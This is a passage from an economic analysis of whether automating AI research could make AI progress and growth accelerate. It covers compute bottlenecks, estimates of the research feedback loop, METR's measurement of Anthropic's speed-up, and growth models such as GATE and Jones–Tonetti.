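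| Sample or method | σ, using raw compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but with different compute prices the first version gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, which makes compute and labour mild complements. The second version is more stable but has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate comes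 only from changes in staff numbers, prices and the size of models.

An error in the one-third figure would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same, because the equation's constant term would absorb it. A changing ratio would bias both estimates, and the rise in the development share at the Allen Institute suggests the ratio can change a lot. Training compute also grew steadily while chips got cheaper, which makes it hard to separate the two effects with 27 observations.

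Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. It did change, which counts somewhat against substitution, but the first version also has the better data. Choosing between the two versions requires knowing how large an experiment must be to be informative, which can't be determined from prices and staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

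### Davidson's case against a tight bottleneck

Before Whitfill and Wu, people who discussed the bottleneck had to use estimates of σ from other parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval (2014), for example, estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such estimates exaggerate the problem for AI research.

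Some of Davidson's reasons concern the estimates of σ, which typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Automated research could raise that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Most of the estimates also measure the short run. Over longer periods σ seems closer to one, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in days. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. However, the survey was small and collected only opinions, and a sixfold gain is compatible with most of the ceilings in question.

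Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a developer run more experiments on the same number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many automated researchers. Both inputs then rise in proportion to A, and so does research output, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then once again that r exceeds one.

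Sceptics answer that researchers need to learn what works near the frontier. If a useful test takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a developer with fixed chips can run only a limited number of tests. Better algorithms make the model in each test more capable but do not reduce the compute the test needs.

Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He also argues that over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, as the sceptic claims, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson argues that it did not.

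This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is near zero, but weaker evidence against moderate complementarity. The number of researchers was growing quickly, which could have made up for fewer experiments per researcher. Some of the measured progress may also have come from larger training runs (scale-dependent innovation), which could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

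Researchers could also choose their experiments better. Davidson expects abundant AI labour to produce better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. The gain could be large, but it has a limit. If the agent in Karpathy's test had known in advance which 20 of its 700 changes would work, it would have needed only a thirty-fifth as many runs. Better judgement could not reduce the number any further, and new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

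Finally, Davidson finds the ceilings implied by economic estimates implausibly low, since unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely make progress more than ten times as fast. A sceptic could still accept a low ceiling. Developers might also find routes to better AI that need few large experiments, such as improving the software around a model, and they need only one such route to work. Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

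With equal weights, this range puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. Davidson concludes that the bottleneck would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that it would matter earlier, since a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research only 10-fold at the bottom of the range, compared with 32-fold at the top. What Davidson calls a rough note gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

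### Measuring the bottleneck by experiment

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data can add little more to the debate. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If researchers with a tenth of the compute find nearly as many improvements, compute is not much of a bottleneck. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The main obstacle is that a test at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

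As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised trials of this kind among the data they would like AI companies to produce. Because such trials are expensive, they suggest using AI agents instead of human teams, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey like that could detect very strong complementarity, but it would miss the differences that matter most for acceleration. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 41% if σ is 1 and by 40% if σ is 0.83. No manager could tell these apart, yet adding unlimited labour would raise output without limit in the first case and at most 32-fold in the second. Experiments with AI agents could be much more informative, because researchers can increase the amount of AI labour a thousandfold.

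METR (2026) has taken a step towards such measurements. It set out to account separately for the costs of AI tokens, experimental compute and human labour in the speed contest for GPT-2-sized models. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR proposes using such figures to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. The horizon compares people with agents and does not measure how well either can replace compute. The contest's training runs are also tiny, so a shortage of compute would matter less there than at the frontier.

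Changes inside AI companies may provide further evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, while the company's compute spending grows about threefold a year. AI labour is therefore growing much faster than compute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI has said that its researchers are running more experiments as a result. The company also said that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the use of agents.

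### If progress depends only on compute

Whitfill and colleagues work out what would follow if compute were the only bottleneck. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they put experimental compute in the Jones equation in place of researchers:

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

In the long run, efficiency then grows at r times the growth rate of E. METR's time horizon depends on effective compute with elasticity ε, as in the growth accounting, so its growth rate is ε(g_T + r·g_E). If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, this becomes

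g_horizon = ε(1 + r)·g

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate in log points would halve, and a horizon that had doubled every seven months would eventually double every 14 months.

Under this model, a slowdown in compute also slows capability, but it does not change which grows faster. Capability grows faster than compute only if ε(1 + r) is above one. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.96 for OpenAI, the product is about 0.9 if ε is 0.45 and 1.2 if ε is 0.62, the two values derived earlier from families of models. One result is below one and the other is above it, so the data do not settle this question either.

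Whitfill and colleagues projected the time horizon using OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending, as reported in the press, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay a model that succeeds half the time on tasks taking people a month from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins. They also found weak evidence that each increase in compute brings a smaller percentage gain in the horizon than the last. If so, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

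They checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, from which they had estimated ε to be 0.45. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the assumption that ε is constant, but it does not test whether experimental compute is the only input to research, because all the models in a family use the same methods.

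That assumption rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Better AI adds nothing to research in the equation, so the growth rate of efficiency must fall if compute is fixed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present their forecasts as valid only until such an acceleration begins. In an appendix, they add human researchers and find that halving compute growth would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes the staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than a workforce of AI agents could grow.

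The simple model also fits recent data less well than the data it was built on. It assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but their growth has sped up since 2023, while growth in training compute does not seem to have sped up. Under the model, the speed-up would then have to come from faster growth in experimental compute, but companies publish too little about their experimental compute to check this.

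## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so economists can try to measure the strength of this feedback loop now instead of inferring it from research that people did alone.

### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better methods. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. With chips and staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

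r × s × ε > 1

Here r is the returns to research, s is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%, and ε is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The condition follows from the Jones equation. If research effort grows as A^(sε), the growth rate of efficiency varies with A^(λsε − β), which rises with A only if λsε exceeds β. In the simple model with fixed chips, the research workforce grows in proportion to A, so sε equals one.

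The condition describes the loop at one moment, while Tadepalli's two conditions describe what happens once technology is far more advanced. The condition also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which can pay for more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have all grown roughly threefold a year. They set ε at 6.5, measuring capability as e^ECI. s is then the proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point, and the loop sustains itself if s is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

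The paper has almost no direct evidence on s, so its estimate is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gives s = ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop would then be 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold would have taken a 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

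Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The figure also covers only labour, while research effort includes compute for experiments. Kwa (2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, when compute is fixed, research speed rises with labour productivity to the power 0.55. A fourfold gain in labour productivity then makes research 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% faster per ECI point.

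The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. At an r of 2.1, which tenfold yearly efficiency growth would imply, the threshold would be only 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. At an r of 0.5, which allows for gains that came from larger training runs, it would be 31%. The growth of research effort is partly a guess, because companies do not publish how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues consider ε the best-measured of the three terms, despite the problem of scale dependence.

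They also expect s to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A second loop could add to the first, since better methods can make automated researchers cheaper to run without making them more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could push the loops' combined strength over the threshold when the first loop alone falls short, but they think the second loop is currently weak. When METR let an agent work on a contest to train GPT-2-sized models quickly, its progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars.

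### What researchers say about their own productivity

Most of the evidence on s comes from asking people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because people may take on work that AI has made quick but that was never important, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset.

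Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know the research on this bias, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

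That trial involved much weaker models, but newer trials have a selection problem. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that developers were withholding the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because the trial might have required them to work without it. METR therefore considers the measured gain a likely lower bound.

In Anthropic's internal surveys, researchers' estimates of their gain from AI have risen steeply. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a median estimate of twofold for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of fourfold for Mythos Preview. Fewer than 20 people answered the Opus survey, while about 130 answered the Mythos survey, a poll on the company's messaging system. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain from Mythos was about 1.6-fold. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small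 sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Code output and spending on agents

Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this figure overstates the gain in research productivity but still implies a large one. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, their productivity rises with the square root of code output, so eight times as much code makes them 2.8 times as productive.

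This result barely depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers would spend less of their time coding as coding got faster. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to have made coding far more than eight times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. Across a wide range of assumptions, the productivity gain stays between 2.6- and 3.1-fold.

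The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to 2.3- to 2.7-fold. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. By a rough estimate, programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote code about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for that as well lowers the gain to about twofold. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise in output, which went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025. But some of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5-fold, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

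Greenblatt's rule converts these estimates into research speed with compute fixed:

| Estimate | Labour productivity | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4- to 2-fold | 1.2- to 1.5-fold |
| Greenblatt, Mythos Preview | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | 4-fold | 2.1-fold |

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds the models valuable, but it measures compute use rather than research output.

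If the share itself were known, it would give another estimate of s. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a company that divides its budget efficiently,

s = γ × share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers

where γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 when capability is e^ECI. At the top of that range, the company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers for s to reach 15%, and at the bottom it would have to spend all of it. This suggests that the loop is still below the threshold, but γ comes from combining two studies of different tasks and older models.

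### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its November 2026 assessment, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving instead of how productive its researchers felt. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

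The result depends partly on which models METR counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

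METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Such factors can have large effects. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, and that earlier acceleration coincided with new training methods and longer reasoning. METR also reported that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

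Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Of these, the estimates of algorithmic progress would have been the most useful for judging how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling.

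Anthropic's statements have also varied. In August it said in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold, which a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI would meet. In early November Anthropic said in the S-1 filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, it said it had done so, based on the progress it expects from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

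If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that research improves only the methods, while training compute contributes the rest of the growth. In the earlier worked example, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Doubling the growth of effective compute without faster growth in chips would require efficiency to grow 40-fold a year, which is 3.4 times the old rate in log points. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be about nine times as productive. Cotra estimates about ten times, partly because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported 12-fold gains.

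These figures are hard to reconcile with Kwa's 2.5, even though Kwa's estimate is a few months older and covers only help with coding. The low end of METR's range fits Kwa's estimate better, since a 1.3-fold speed-up in the same example requires researchers to be only 2.7 times as productive.

The rise from a fourfold gain to the reported 12-fold gain puts the loop above the threshold of 15% per ECI point only if the newer internal models scored less than about seven points above Mythos Preview. Seven points is about half a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

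### How a loop below the threshold can double growth

Anthropic's supply of compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so a doubling in pace does not show that progress would accelerate with compute fixed. Let P be the product r × s × ε. If effective compute rises by 1% for any reason, the resulting increase in capability and research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by P%. That raises effective compute again, which adds another P²%, and so on. If P is below one, these gains add up to a finite total, and in the long run

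growth in effective compute = growth without AI's help / (1 − P)

AI doubles the growth rate when P is 0.5, which means the feedback loop is only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. At the calibrated value of 0.56, AI multiplies the growth rate by 2.3. These multipliers apply to growth that comes from adding chips and staff, so if both stopped growing, the growth rate would fall towards zero.

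Growing compute also feeds the research directly. Kwa calculates that tripling a company's compute raises its research input 1.6-fold even if AI adds nothing.

METR's estimate is not enough to determine P, because the formula describes long-run growth and the speed-up is only about a year old. Coding agents may have caused a one-off jump in research effort whose effect will fade as ideas get harder to find. The loop may also still be getting stronger. If P rose from 0.5 to 0.75, growth would double again, even with P still below one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

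### Narrow and broad capability

All of these measures treat capability as one quantity, but the loop depends only on the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability does not. For example, if efficiency grew twice as fast but each percentage gain added half as much broad capability as before, broad capability would grow no faster.

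This could happen because AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing software, solving mathematical problems and speeding up training code. Other abilities may depend on scarce data or on judgements that are hard to score. The compute needed for a fixed level of coding ability could then fall very quickly while the compute needed to manage, say, a long, poorly defined project fell much more slowly.

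Uneven progress within AI research could also end an acceleration early. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient while the other stays the same. The run still needs just over half of the original compute, so the total gain is less than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to test, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

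The evidence so far mostly concerns narrow capability. METR's doubling refers to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that its gains came mainly from engineering rather than research judgement. Judgement also seems to be improving. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its researchers' own, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

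In the wider economy, nine in ten executives in a survey of more than 5,000 reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Either slow adoption or AI's limited ability across a broad range of tasks could explain this result. Progress in narrow areas might also spread to other areas, for instance if AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

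## Economy-wide models in which output pays for more chips

In the previous section's loop, better methods produce better AI, which in turn finds better methods, while chips and staff stay fixed. In practice, AI companies spend much of their income on more chips, which run more AI. If AI also raises output in the rest of the economy, that output can pay for more chips. Growth can then accelerate even if better software alone would not accelerate it, but in most of these models computing power also grows very quickly.

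### From one sector to several

Suppose an economy produces a single good from capital K and labour N:

Y = K^α · N^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of income, about one-third. Doubling capital raises output by only 26%, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. If AI can do a share f_Y of the labour, companies can buy that share in the form of chips. When f_Y is 20%, doubling all capital, including chips, raises output by 38%. When f_Y is 100%, output doubles, and the economy can grow for as long as it keeps investing, though at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one.

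For acceleration, technology has to improve as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, link the production of goods to research on software, on computer hardware and on everything else. In a simplified version, the amount of AI labour is

M = S · H · K_M

where S is the AI work done per operation, H is the number of operations per dollar of chips, and K_M is the value of the chips, which grows in step with output. Suppose M rises by 1% and AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research. Research effort then rises by f_S%, and S eventually rises by f_S/β_S%, where β_S is how quickly software ideas get harder to find. The same reasoning applies to hardware. Research in other fields raises output, and so the money available for chips.

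Adding up these effects gives the total percentage by which M rises again. If it is more than 1%, each round of gains is larger than the last. The condition for explosive growth is therefore

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The subscripts stand for goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A). Each f is the share of a sector's labour tasks that AI performs. The last term contains 1 − α because higher output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output again.

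Each 1/β is the returns to research, r, in that field. Davidson and colleagues set β_S at 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1, based on past research. With α at one-third, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5·f_H + 0.48·f_A > 1

| Where AI performs tasks | Calculation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 1 / 7.48 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 / 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 1 / 5 | 20% |
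| Software research only | 1 / 1 | 100% only reaches the threshold |
| Other research only | 1 / 0.48 | impossible |

Hardware research has such a large weight because chips have improved enormously for each doubling of research effort. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a hardware research task matters about ten times as much as automating a task in goods production. With the values above, it matters five times as much as automating a task in goods production and ten times as much as automating one in other research.

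The low thresholds therefore depend on chips continuing to improve as they have. If the returns to hardware research fell from 5 to 1, the share of tasks needed in every sector would rise from 13% to 29%.

Growth speeds up well before the threshold. In the simplified version, automating a share f of tasks in every sector multiplies long-run output growth by (1 − f)/(1 − 7.48f). This factor is 1.4 at 4% automation, 2.3 at 8% and 8.6 at 12%. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8% automation would double long-run growth. They warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

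In the best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and a singularity follows within six years. With that much automation, the sum in the condition is about 1.32, well above the threshold of 1. Software contributes 1 and hardware research 0.25, so hardware research accounts for most of the excess. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and they describe it as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration.

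### How much of the growth comes from chips

If AI does all software research and r for software is exactly 1, even a little automation elsewhere makes growth explosive. If r for software is 0.5, full automation contributes 0.5 to the sum, and automating 10% of hardware research could contribute the other 0.5. Weak returns in software therefore do not rule out explosive growth, but they make it depend on more and better chips.

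The model also gives the mix of inputs. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector and the economy is below the threshold, the long-run growth of AI labour, in log points, divides as follows:

| Source of growth in AI labour | Share |
|---|---|
| Better software | 13% |
| More operations per dollar of chips | 67% |
| More spending on chips | 20% |

Physical compute therefore supplies 87% of the growth in effective compute, compared with 58% in the earlier example based on recent training runs. Under the growth accounting, capability grows faster than physical compute only if its elasticity to effective compute is above 0.87. The estimates of this elasticity for METR's time horizon are all lower, from 0.44 to 0.74.

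Energy use can grow much more slowly than compute because better chips do more operations per joule. Recently, operations per joule have grown about 1.4-fold a year and operations per dollar about 1.5-fold. If the relationship between these rates continued, AI's energy use would grow about a third as fast as AI labour, in log points, but still faster than output.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, and estimates how likely each is to sustain acceleration on its own. The estimates, which ignore regulation and other human obstacles, are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The chance rises to 90% for all three together, because their r values add up.

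Forethought starts with an r of about 5 for chip technology and lowers it to 3 because human thought is only part of what goes into hardware research. It then doubles this because better chips also allow more capable models, and reduces it to about 4 because ideas get harder to find. Chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots, and any improvement in the robots would add to that. It also needs the most material and energy. These estimates come from a rough research note and rest largely on judgement.

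### The loop inside one company

Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in such models can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. As its models improve, the company earns more and buys more chips, even if the wider economy is unaffected. They consider this effect already obvious. The loop can also work without better algorithms, since revenue can pay for a larger training run, which produces a better model and more revenue.

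Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds these economic loops to the research loop, whose strength they put at 0.56. The other 0.44 would have to come from extra revenue. Suppose that a company's chips grow in proportion to its revenue, that compute makes up two-thirds of its research spending, and that the other elasticities are those used earlier. Then

0.56 + 6.5·y + 6.5 × (2/3)·y > 1

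where y is the proportional rise in revenue from one extra ECI point. The second term is the effect of larger training runs, and the third is the effect of more compute for research. The condition holds if y is above about 4%.

Frontier models gain about 14 ECI points a year, so better models would have to raise revenue by more than 70% a year. A successful AI company might manage that for a while, but the whole economy grows by only about 2% a year. The company's loop can therefore be strong while the economy's is weak, but only while the company keeps taking a larger share of the world's spending and chips. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

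### GATE

The condition of Davidson and colleagues shows whether growth accelerates, but not how much an economy should invest along the way. Epoch AI built a simulation for this purpose, which it describes in *GATE* (2025), short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model". It has three linked parts:

- The AI development part turns investment in chips, factories and research into effective compute.
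- The automation part calculates which tasks that compute can automate and how much AI labour is available for each.
- The economic part calculates output, some of which then goes back into AI.

In the model, hardware research provides more operations for the same money, and software research gets more from each operation, but both kinds of efficiency have ceilings. As both approach their ceilings, effective compute can grow only if the economy adds chips, so physical inputs have to grow as fast as effective compute. The model also includes energy limits and the heat that large-scale computing releases. Building too many chips or factories at once raises their cost, so the economy can't expand them instantly.

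In the simulation, a planner who knows the future divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise people's long-run welfare from consumption. Early investment is attractive because the planner counts the value of all the work that AI will later do. The simulated path of compute investment therefore shows what would be worthwhile under the chosen assumptions, and is a poor forecast of what companies will do.

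Two optional settings make the planner behave more like real investors. One makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation will take, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. The other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, so it invests too little.

*GATE* leaves out several problems from earlier sections by assuming that data cannot become scarce and that an algorithmic improvement has the same effect at every scale of training. It also omits technological progress outside AI, which Davidson and colleagues include as a separate term in their condition. Users can choose how well tasks substitute for one another, the assumption economists disagree about most.

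### Tasks that stay slow

The 13% threshold is based on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, but many economists think the elasticity is lower. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that with a lower elasticity, tasks in which productivity grows slowly can restrain growth even if AI automates most of the economy, although growth could still explode if AI automated all production and research.

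Computers are the standard example of how tasks that still need people limit the gains from faster machines. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that AI must automate the vast majority of such "weak links" before growth accelerates.

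Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the gain from doing some tasks infinitely well while the rest of the economy stays the same:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here, s is the share of GDP spent on those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that work done at a computer accounts for one-third.

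| σ | Infinite productivity in software | Infinite productivity in all computer-based work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | output rises 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They also simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over tasks in production and research. If automation continues as it has in US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

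In a faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

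In their model, too, growth explodes only if the strength of the feedback exceeds one. It is 0.95 in the historical case and 2.06 in the computer case. Even at 2.06, slow tasks delay the explosion by decades. Passing a threshold like that of Davidson and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how soon growth would take off.

The evidence for the historical case is fairly weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a method they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1. They also warn that the numbers in their March 2026 draft may change. In the version that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*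 (2026) discusses, growth in the fastest case reaches 13% by 2040.

Slow tasks have mixed effects on chip and energy use. They reduce the income available to buy chips, but they also mean that the economy could add a lot of computing power and get little extra output.

### Restrepo's model with finite compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the opposite assumption, that AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough compute. The limit is then the amount of compute. If all work is essential to growth, output in the long run is

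Y = a · (Q + Q_L)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, Q_L is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and a is a constant. Compute and human work are added together, so at any moment AI can add no more than a·Q.

Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. World AI computing power has recently doubled about every seven months. At that rate, computers would match eight billion brains in 10 to 13 years. Better algorithms would shorten that time by reducing the computation each task takes, but Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop.

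From then on, output grows exactly as fast as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If β is 3.1, the value Davidson and colleagues use for general research, compute growth of 10% a year makes output grow about 13% a year. Scientific progress can therefore make output grow faster than compute in the long run, even after AI algorithms have stopped improving.

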